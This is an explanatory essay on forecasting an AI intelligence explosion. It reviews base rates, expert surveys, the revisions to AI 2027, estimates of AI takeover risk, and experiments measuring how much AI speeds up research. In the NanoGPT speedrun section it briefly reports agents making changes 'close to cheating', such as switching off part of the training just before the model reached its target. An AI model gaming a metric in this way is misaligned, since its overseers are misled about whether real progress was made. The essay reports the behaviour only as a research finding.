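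Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent far more time than most people engaging with Yudkowsky's arguments, and that his responses had gone well beyond projecting a growth rate from past transitions. He saw the inside and outside views as ends of a range rather than two separate methods. Forecasters near the outside end use features that anyone can observe and whose value is widely known, while those near the inside end use hidden features and longer chains of inference. He thought the main question was how well past evidence supports the concepts a forecaster uses. Another commenter cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that simple statistical models generally beat experts at predicting political events. Those events are much more varied than students' essays, so the outside view can work beyond the easiest cases.

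Yudkowsky's objection is stronger against a single number than against base rates in general. Forecasters can state their reference classes before they calculate, use several, and show how much the results differ, as Davidson did. They can also test a class on earlier data, as Hanson did with his curves up to 1900. These steps don't identify the right class for human-level AI, but they do expose a forecast that depends entirely on one comparison. One example is the claim that hopes of a new world never come true, which rests on a loose resemblance and contains no information about computers.

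### When the cause of a trend changes

Even a well-chosen reference class fails as a guide if the causes of the old pattern have changed. Yudkowsky took this argument, in his 2013 paper, from the economist Robert Lucas. While the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, was trying to restrain inflation, economists observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relation known as the Phillips curve. When the Federal Reserve accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the relation shifted. Lucas concluded that forecasters need to model the causes of behaviour, since a pattern observed under one policy may not survive another.

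Yudkowsky applied the Lucas critique to a graph of Kurzweil's. The graph showed the power of a $1,000 computer rising at the same steady rate before and after it equalled a human brain, and even after it equalled a billion brains. But engineers produce that rise by thinking. If human engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months, engineers who run on computers should produce hyperbolic growth, with each doubling taking half as long as the last and speed becoming infinite after three years. Yudkowsky did not believe those numbers, but he thought faster engineers would push growth above the old trend, and that anyone who expected the trend to continue unchanged had to explain why chips would become harder to design just as engineers became faster.

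Hanson's answer, in a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes, was that it is "way too easy, to generate new mechanisms, accounts, theories, and abstractions". He wanted people to test new ideas on nearby, well-understood cases before applying them to a distant future. Chip speeds and economic output can be measured, but Yudkowsky's argument relied on quantities nobody had measured, such as the difficulty of a design problem. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, examples of single large innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change Hanson's mind, as could, especially, evidence of important design differences between human and other primate brains. He also wanted to see concrete outside-view models from people who expected AI soon.

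The Lucas critique identifies a real danger, but it cannot be used to make a forecast, because knowing that a cause will change does not tell us how large the effect will be. Yudkowsky conceded that his own model made only vague, qualitative predictions. Hanson's requirement is reasonable, and later attempts to estimate returns to research from past software progress partly meet it. The requirement also applies to Hanson's own forecast, because nobody has tested a two-week doubling time on any nearby economy.

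Davidson's method of counting by research effort partly meets both demands. It uses only a simple record of inputs and failures, but instead of years, which cause nothing by themselves, it counts work that might plausibly produce AGI. It would still miss a change in how much each unit of work achieves, for example if AI became better at research than people.

### Moving a base rate with evidence

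A base rate gives a starting estimate, which evidence about the particular case should change. The calculation is easiest with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing the evidence if the event will happen divided by the probability of seeing it if the event won't.

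The 15.6% chance of human-level AI in the ten years after 2009 is equivalent to odds of 10 to 54. Suppose that early in 2010 a laboratory had demonstrated one program that taught itself dozens of games and used what it learned in one to play another. If we think such a demonstration had a 60% chance of appearing by then if human-level AI was less than ten years away, and a 20% chance if it was not, the likelihood ratio is 60/20, or 3. Multiplying the original odds by 3 gives 30 to 54, which is a probability of 30/84, or 35.7%.

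The result depends on both assumed percentages and just as much on the starting point. A forecaster who thought the demonstration 50% likely even without human-level AI on the way would have a ratio of only 1.2 and end at 18.2%. Simon's early programs were impressive but misleading in this way, because they could solve tidy problems whether or not general intelligence was near. A forecaster who begins from 2.8%, the figure that follows from a 1-in-300 start, would reach only 7.9% with the original ratio of 3.

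The same calculation can show how strong someone's evidence would have to be to justify their forecast. In 2011 Legg gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2018, close to the 11% that Laplace's rule gives for those seven years. He also gave it a 50% chance by 2028, while the rule gives 23%. To justify the higher figure, what he knew about hardware, algorithms and the brain would have to be about 3.3 times as likely if human-level AI was coming by 2028 as if it was not. With a 1-in-300 start, it would have to be about 21 times as likely, so someone could find Legg's evidence quite good and still reject his conclusion.

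Yudkowsky argues that a forecaster should almost never find strong evidence on both sides of the same question, because strong evidence is evidence we would rarely see if the claim were false. A forecaster who lists many supposedly powerful arguments both for and against human-level AI within ten years has therefore given some of them likelihood ratios that are too extreme.

Forecasters also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. If a second demonstration with a ratio of 3 were independent of the first, the odds in the example would rise to 90 to 54, or 62.5%. But if the same program performed well on another set of similar games, as anyone who saw the first result would expect, the probability would stay near 35.7%.

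## What experts have judged, from 2009 to 2026

Most people can't reliably estimate such likelihood ratios themselves, so they ask experts. In early 2009, two groups of AI researchers gave answers that seemed to conflict. A panel of leading scientists doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen, while the typical respondent at a conference on AGI gave a 50% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2040.

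### The panel and the conference

The president of the AAAI, the American AI society, convened a panel on the long-term effects of AI in 2008. Its members talked by email and telephone for several months, then met at Asilomar in California at the end of February 2009. *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, by the co-chairs Horvitz and Selman (2009), reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. One subgroup wanted to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But some panelists recommended more research to define "intelligence explosion" better and to distinguish different kinds of accelerating intelligence.

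That request makes the panel's verdict harder to interpret, because without an agreed definition, one member could have been doubting that a program would outgrow humanity overnight while another doubted that there would be a decade of unusually fast research. Horvitz and Selman reported no vote, probability or date. They mentioned a rationale for scientists' "overall comfort" but didn't explain it. The panelists were well known for their work on AI, which made them good judges of the programs of 2009. They had also spent their careers in a field whose scientists, according to the co-chairs, openly called its pace somewhat disappointing.

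The conference, AGI-09, took place in Washington the following month. *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 attendees. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students, and most of the others worked for research organisations or companies. Seventeen of the 21 were doing AI research. The respondents estimated when AI would pass the Turing test, solve problems as well as a third-grade schoolchild, do science worthy of a Nobel prize, and exceed the human level.

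For the Turing test, AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* gives median dates of 2020 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%. Legg's 50% date of 2028 was early even compared with these respondents' forecasts. The answers depend on which version of the test people had in mind. The organisers told those who asked to assume a one-hour conversation rather than a five-minute one, which a chatbot might pass by trickery. A program has since passed a five-minute test, so the version matters when scoring the forecasts.

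Respondents moved their dates by only a few years when they assumed that AGI research would receive $100 billion a year. (A typing error changed the sum to $1 billion on some forms.) Several thought that progress needed theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, or that so much money would distract researchers. Goertzel, whose own forecast had depended on funding, and his co-authors argued that these respondents were very likely sincere, because they would have gained most from the money.

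People who think AGI is close are more likely to work on it, so those who attend a conference on AGI are not typical AI researchers. Respondents to a 2006 poll at AI@50, a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary, were more sceptical. Asked when computers would simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41% chose "more than 50 years" and another 41% chose "never". Goertzel and his co-authors wrote that their results broadly agreed with this poll, even though only 18% of its respondents expected success within fifty years.

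The panel and the survey contradict each other less directly than they seem to. The survey's respondents estimated when machines would reach certain abilities, while the panel was sceptical about what would happen once machines could design better machines. A researcher could have given even odds of human-level AI by 2040 and still doubted that an explosion would follow.

### Surveys of when

Researchers have surveyed expert opinion on human-level AI since 1972, when Donald Michie polled 67 people working in AI and computer science. The table shows some of the twenty surveys listed in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), which the group updated until January 2024.

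| Survey | People | What they had to date | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 | 67 | Intelligence "at adult human level" | – | 2022 (median date; no probabilities) | – |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Passing the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 35 | Replacing people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| AGI conference, 2012 | 72 | Most professions, as well as a typical person | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
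| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | The same | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Greek AI association, 2013 | 26 | The same | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| AI Impacts, 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2025 | 2061 | – |
| AI Impacts, 2022 | 461 | The same | 2029 | 2060 | 2288 |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | 1,714 | The same | 2027 | 2047 | 2186 |

The early surveys were small. For *Machine Intelligence Survey* (2011), Sandberg and Bostrom polled people at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford that January. They told readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt" because the participants had selected themselves. The dates by which individuals gave human-level AI a 50% chance of arriving ranged from 2030 to 3050, and two people implied that it would never arrive. The median participant also gave IBM's Watson a 64.5% chance of beating human champions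 at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* the following month, which it did.

Three of the groups in the table answered the same question in 2012 and 2013, so comparing them gives some idea of how much the forecast depends on who is asked. Their even-odds dates differ by only ten years. But all three groups were small, and few participants came from outside AI or the philosophy of AI.

From 2016 AI Impacts surveyed people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences, a much better sample of working researchers, but the response rate was only 21% in 2016 and fell to 15% in 2023. The even-odds date barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved thirteen years earlier in the 2023 survey. OpenAI had released ChatGPT between the last two surveys, and researchers were presumably reacting to what they had just seen. An estimate that can move so far in a year is not a stable measurement, and the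 2023 answers predate three further years of progress.

The wording of the question affected forecasts even more than ChatGPT did. In 2016 AI Impacts asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others when machines would be able to do this for every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Yet the median was around 2060 for tasks and after 2100 for occupations. Respondents may have thought of a few jobs that are hard to automate when they read "occupation", or of current benchmarks when they read "task". Either way, many did not have a settled date in mind.

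Hanson tried to avoid such guesses by asking roughly ten AI experts how far their own subfield had come toward human-level ability in the past twenty years. Nearly all whose subfield had not already passed that level answered less than 10% of the way. At a constant pace, reaching human-level ability would take more than 200 years. Of the six who also commented on acceleration, only one had seen any. The experts had witnessed the progress they were asked about, but converting their answers into a date assumes a constant pace, which people who expect an explosion reject.

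### Surveys of what would follow

Fewer surveys asked what would happen after human-level AI arrived. In 2012 and 2013 Bostrom and another philosopher, Vincent Müller, asked the three groups above and a group of highly cited AI researchers how soon after that point machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions. The median answer was a 10% chance within two years and a 75% chance within thirty. In 2022 AI Impacts asked a similar question about machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" and got medians of 10% and 60% for the same periods.

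Respondents to the 2022 survey also judged the argument that, if AI did nearly all research and development, the feedback loop might make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The median respondent thought there was about an even chance that this was broadly correct.

The typical researcher in these surveys did not expect a fast takeoff, but did not dismiss the mechanism behind it. Researchers gave both answers on the assumption that human-level AI already exists, so neither answer indicates when it will arrive.

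### Why opinion changed after the panel

In *Intelligence Explosion*, slides for a talk, the panel's co-chair Selman said that many AI researchers changed their minds roughly five years after the Asilomar meeting. He said the main reason was that machine perception was starting to work after more than fifty years. Researchers had developed methods for reasoning, planning and search on the assumption that something else would supply a description of the world, but robots could not do so. Selman's example was Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, which drove "blind". Once programs could see and hear, engineers could connect them to decades of existing work.

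Selman also credited deep learning, which he took as support for Moravec's view that AI progress is limited mainly by hardware. The core ideas of deep learning dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data than were available then. Many researchers had given up on neural networks and did not expect the advance. Companies such as Google, Facebook and Baidu then invested in the field on an unprecedented scale.

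Selman watched this happen and his account is believable, but he offered no poll to show how many people had changed their minds. The surveys show no matching shift towards earlier dates. The median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was between 2035 and 2050 in the small surveys from 2009 to 2013, and 2061 in the much broader survey of 2016. No survey covered the same people before and after the change, so researchers may have begun to take the prospect seriously without expecting it sooner. Selman's reasons also concern how hard human-level AI is to build, and programs that can see are not evidence that ideas for improving AI will stay easy to find.

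### Researchers inside and outside the companies

By 2025, the researchers best placed to see AI working on AI were mostly at a few companies. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people from companies and universities in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty of them called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. Still, sixteen gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Eleven mentioned limits on computing power and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished carrying out experiments from having good ideas, which many expected to be harder for AI.

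Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvement, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new concepts to overcome. One doctoral student argued that a model has little from which to learn to recognize ideas that will change the field, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will. A former company researcher said that insiders had watched one objection after another turn out to be false.

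Interviewees also gave social reasons for each side's view. One said that academics who talk about an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others said that people who already believe in rapid progress leave universities for AI companies, and that companies answerable to investors have reason to exaggerate.

The interviews are better evidence of why people disagree than of how many hold each view. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and 25 took part. The team found some participants by searching for papers with phrases such as "intelligence explosion", and others through personal contacts and recommendations. People who find the subject silly are less likely to have written such papers or to spend an hour discussing it.

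### The September 2026 paper

On 28 September 2026, a group of 22 authors took a public position on the question that the 2009 panel had left vague. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defined an explosion as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, driven by AI, that compresses years of advances into months or less. The group included the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the 2009 panel. Horvitz had not necessarily changed his view, because in 2009 he was summarising other people's views, and the new paper does not call an explosion likely.

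Chan and colleagues claim that AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years, that this could set off an explosion, and that governments should prepare. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers at a running cost like today's, one leading company's computers could run the equivalent of millions of them. In considering possible obstacles, they rely on Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for diminishing returns. If r stayed at those levels and there were no other obstacles, AI progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation.

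The second condition matters a great deal, because those estimates all fell below 1 when Ho and Whitfill allowed for a fixed supply of chips. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on computing power mixed. They have no direct evidence on whether long training runs would hold progress back, and no data on which research tasks will be hardest to automate. They think AI has not yet raised productivity enough to start an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

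The authors' agreement adds less to the theoretical estimates than their number suggests, because Davidson and Eth, who produced some of the main estimates of r, are among them, and the argument about returns is largely the one those two had already published. The eminent authors add their judgement that the argument deserves a government's attention. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, went further and reported them as saying that self-improving models "will" create an explosion, but added later in the article that they thought it far from certain.

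### AI 2027 and its revisions

The AI Futures Project has put dates on the same process and changed them often. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, described a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's numbers for 2025 with events and found progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. The scenario allowed roughly 20 months before the takeoff began and 32 before it ended. At 65% of the pace, these become 31 and 49 months, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%.

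Besides the Superhuman AI Researcher, the group forecasts a milestone called the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software.

| Date | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | Scenario: automated coding to superintelligence during 2027 |
| About January 2026 | Daniel Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder: late 2029 |
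| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo: 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All the authors: a Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, explained the April change. The time horizons of new models were growing faster than they had assumed, and Kokotajlo now estimated a doubling time of four months. He also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because a new Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, had impressed him. With a four-month doubling time, that cut alone brings the date forward by about six months, so a sizeable part of the revision came from one person's impression of one model. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, acknowledged that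 it was unclear whether any finite time horizon was the right threshold, and they added methods based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

The November revision followed an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. In the update, they also put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

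For one new forecast, they reran the old model and kept only the runs that matched METR's figure, which gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. But few runs matched, so the forecast depends on a small and unusual part of the model's output. The forecasters were not sure why the model had gone wrong. Their simpler extrapolations do not rely on those rare runs and mostly point to the second half of 2027 or to mid-2028, though several use figures that Anthropic reported about its own work.

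### Christiano and the sceptics

Christiano, who had predicted a slow takeoff in 2018, gave his view in an interview a few days later. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at "maybe a 1/3", provided that developers did not slow down. He also said that the risk of an AI takeover in the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". This was a looser estimate than the headlines suggested, since he was choosing between two orders of magnitude. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but said he was speaking as a private citizen. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he changed his view because of METR's finding and the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

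His new forecast may conflict with his old one. If superintelligence arrived in 2027 and world output doubled within a year soon afterwards, there would be no time for the four-year doubling he had expected first. Both forecasts could still hold if superintelligence took longer to transform the economy.

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who debated Kokotajlo later that month, expects full automation much later, with a median of 2040. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that Erdil gives about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil has previously argued that a shortage of chips for experiments would hold automated researchers back. He is less sceptical than the 2009 panel. Evidence four times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't would raise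 his estimate from 20% to 50%. For 2027, he predicts AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

François Chollet, an AI researcher whom Field and colleagues cite as a critic, rejects the idea of an explosion more completely. He argued in 2017 that a mind's abilities depend on its body, its surroundings and the civilisation that trained it, so a cleverer program does not gain the power to improve itself without limit. He added that science already builds on its own results, yet advances steadily because each field gets harder as it grows. This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but we can't tell from the history of human science how strong they would be if the workforce grew a thousandfold.

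Other sceptics rely on their own experience at work. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), who expects superintelligence by 2030, answered a reader who uses AI all day and sees nothing like what Patel describes. Patel largely accepted the observation. He had argued for a year and a half that current models' limited ability to learn holds them back at work. He and the reader differ over whether that limit will last, and the reader's experience of today's models is weak evidence about that.

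### Interest, shared evidence and moving dates

Commercial interest is an obvious reason for suspicion, since investors are more likely to back a company that might soon build superintelligence. Five of the September paper's 22 authors have ties to large AI developers, though they wrote in a personal capacity. The five include Dawn Song of Berkeley, who is also a vice-president at Meta, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Stan's *The window for action may close* (2026). Chatham House, a London institute, urged readers in *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) to take a warning by Anthropic seriously, but not to let it become an excuse for entrenching American companies.

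However, financial interests do not bias every statement in the same direction. The September authors want governments to consider compulsory reporting and limits on how fast capabilities may grow. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which would be costly for the company on whose board he sits. Insiders also see unreleased models and internal data, so discounting everyone with a financial interest would exclude many of the best-informed experts.

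Shared evidence is a more serious problem for anyone counting how many experts hold a view. The AI Futures forecasters and Christiano both revised their forecasts after the METR report. The mathematician Olle Häggström had already been shortening his timelines, and he wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that hearing Christiano added "further fuel". These three revisions came in the same fortnight, but they were far from independent pieces of evidence. Mowshowitz complained that many of the updates were overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their internal pace for months. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

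A forecaster who learns something important should change the date. Revisions are more worrying if they always go in one direction, because then the forecaster could have predicted them. Kokotajlo's have gone both ways, but a median that moves by a year or more within a few months has a wide margin of error, whatever range the forecaster gives.

*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that experts disagree on whether progress will accelerate or level off. Some observers see the start of Good's feedback loop in current research, while others see the use of an ordinary tool, comparable to replacing paper with spreadsheets. The paper concluded that new measurements may not settle the disagreement, because each side starts from different assumptions about how AI research works.

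## Controlled experiments: does AI speed up research and programming?

An intelligence explosion requires AI to speed up AI research, and experimenters can test part of this directly. They randomly choose which tasks in a set people may use AI for, then compare how long the work takes with and without it. Random assignment should spread hard tasks about equally between the two groups, so a large difference in time is probably due to the AI. Such a trial can show whether the AI available at the time speeds up one kind of work, but not whether the speed-up will keep growing.

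### A trial in which AI slowed programmers down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial, run for METR. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who contribute to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each programmer listed jobs their project needed, such as fixing bugs, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for that job. When they could, most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

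The programmers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each. With AI, the tasks took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning researchers 38%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The programmers accepted less than 44% of what the AI produced, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code. AI also slowed them more on the tasks they knew best, where it could add little to what they knew. Screen recordings showed that with AI they spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more writing instructions for the AI, waiting for it and checking its work.

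The slowdown applies to experts working on old, complicated code with the models of that time, and Becker and colleagues warned against extending it to other settings. The gap between felt and measured speed matters more widely. If people can use AI for many hours and still be wrong about whether it helps, surveys that ask AI company staff how much faster they work are weak evidence.

### When programmers won't work without AI

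METR began a second trial in August 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) described in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten of the original programmers returned and 47 new ones joined, contributing more than 800 tasks in total. They could use any current tools they liked. By then, many programmers had adopted agents such as Claude Code and Codex, AI programs that carry out multi-step jobs with little supervision.

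METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time programmers took by 18% for returning programmers (with an interval from 38% less time to 9% more) and by 4% for new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own shows that AI helped. The change among the returning programmers is still striking, since the same kind of task had previously taken 19% longer with AI.

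The true saving was probably larger, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said he or she avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The coin toss can't correct for this, because it happens after the programmer has chosen which tasks to submit.

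A trial can miss a large saving if programmers hold back the jobs that AI speeds up most. Suppose a programmer has nine jobs that take two hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours by hand and two with AI. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, a saving of 47%. If the programmer holds back the tenth job, even a perfectly run trial would show no saving.

This bias arises only if programmers can predict which tasks AI will speed up most, and a reanalysis of METR's data suggests that they partly can. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speed-up of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that programmers had predicted would go substantially faster with AI.

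METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand. A programmer who starts an agent and then switches to another task can't easily say how long the first took. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) nevertheless concluded that newer models cause "material acceleration". That is plausible, but it depends more on the argument about missing tasks and on what programmers told METR than on the measured times.

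### Other ways to measure the help

In another study, METR (2026) examined 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members using Claude Code for real work in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long each job would have taken an experienced engineer without AI, and METR compared those estimates with the time people spent. By this measure, the work went 1.5 to 13 times as fast. The researcher treated these figures as a soft upper limit and thought the real productivity gain was much lower.

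They are too high partly because people change which tasks they do when AI makes some of them faster. Someone who used to draw one chart a day may draw ten once AI makes drawing each one ten times as fast. AI saves a great deal of time compared with drawing all ten by hand, but nine of them were not worth drawing by hand. METR (2026) therefore distinguishes three measures, which should run from smallest to largest in this order: the speed-up on the tasks people did before AI, the gain in the value of their work, and the speed-up on the tasks they do now. The randomised trials are closest to the first measure and the transcripts to the third.

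In its newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), METR chose the task itself, so participants could not withhold it. METR randomly assigned each participant one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Everyone had eight hours to speed up the same script, which gives an AI model additional training. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

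Nobody in this pilot worked without AI. That avoids the problem of refusals, but it means the 1.8 is the gain from one model to a later one, not the gain over working without AI. If Opus 4.6 already made people faster than they would have been alone, the total gain is larger, but the experiment didn't measure it. The pilot also covered only one task, which had an obvious measure of success.

### Agents in a contest to train a small model

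Some experiments test whether AI agents can improve AI training by themselves. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants set 82 records and cut the time from about 45 minutes to less than two. One training method from the contest, the Muon optimizer, later came into wide use, so the work somewhat resembles real AI research, though on a far smaller scale.

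In July 2026, METR (2026) gave six AI models the previous March's record, about 86 seconds, as a starting point and let each spend up to $10,000 over five days. For a human comparison, METR interviewed two leading contestants, who had spent about 140 hours on six improvements that together saved 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. A broader estimate was 16 hours per 1%, which METR valued at about $2,500.

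OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.1 did not make training faster. Their apparent gains vanished when METR ran their programs again, because training times vary by chance. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. METR summarised each result as an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person would achieve the same gain. With a larger budget, the person would achieve more. The horizon was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Opus 4.8, compared with about $250,000 worth of human work on the whole contest.

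These horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human effort. If a 1% gain costs a person $1,000, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. The comparison also somewhat disadvantages the agents, because METR counted only labour for the contestants but included computing time for experiments in the agents' costs, where it usually made up 70% to 90% of the total. The two contestants METR interviewed had each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for 25 records between them, or about $300 per record, so this probably matters less than the uncertainty about the hours contestants worked.

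The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best agents' ideas good enough to use. GPT-5.5, for example, studied where the time went and found a faster way to feed text to the chips. The maintainer described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs". Others were close to cheating, such as switching off part of the training just before the model reached the target.

METR had not tested Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, as The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out. The AI company Prime Intellect tested them in another branch of the contest, where the aim is to use as few training steps as possible. Its *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models, without internet access. The agents began at 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

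| Model | Fewest steps | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 35.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 39.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52.2% |
| Opus 5 | 2,920 | 53.6% |
| Fable 5 | 2,726 | 81.7% |

Each figure is from a model's best run, and the runs varied a lot. They also differed in length, from about a day for GPT-5.5 to nearly nine days for Fable 5. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect gave every model the same budget.

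The models mostly found the same ideas, and none invented a fundamentally new method. They differed in how well they experimented. Weaker models gave up on an idea after one bad result, even when their own programming error had caused it. Stronger models repeated tests whose results were doubtful and returned to rejected ideas when circumstances changed. Opus 5 set one of its records by adjusting a setting it had dismissed earlier, and Fable 5 found pairs of changes that worsened results separately but improved them together.

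Agents have also beaten the human record in this contest. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) reports that Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps in May 2026, when the human record was 2,990. But those agents could read other contestants' submissions, and they used about 14,000 hours of chip time. People have since brought the record down to 2,600.

### Research without a score

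In the speedrun, a score shows an agent within minutes whether a change helped. Much research has no such score, and the researcher must decide what to test and when an answer is good enough. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) tested agents on this kind of research, using the questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was about how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike the data it learned from. Neither paper was public, so the agents could not look up the answers.

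Kirgis and colleagues gave each question to an agent running on Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and chips for experiments. The original authors then scored the two resulting papers as conference reviewers would, on a scale from 1 to 6. They gave one paper a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults in their computing set-up and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of the eleven collaborators who gave a forecast beforehand had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve. The original authors found the agents' first ideas sensible and close to their own.

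The agents failed because they abandoned those ideas too soon. The one working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six ways of detecting unfamiliar data, rejected them all within 14 hours based on small tests, and then argued that no detector of that kind could work. It had 110 hours left but never tried a new approach. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected the drafts, often for the same faults that the human experts later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

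A second run on the table question, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software, failed in similar ways. It used more realistic data but spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little to test its best idea properly.

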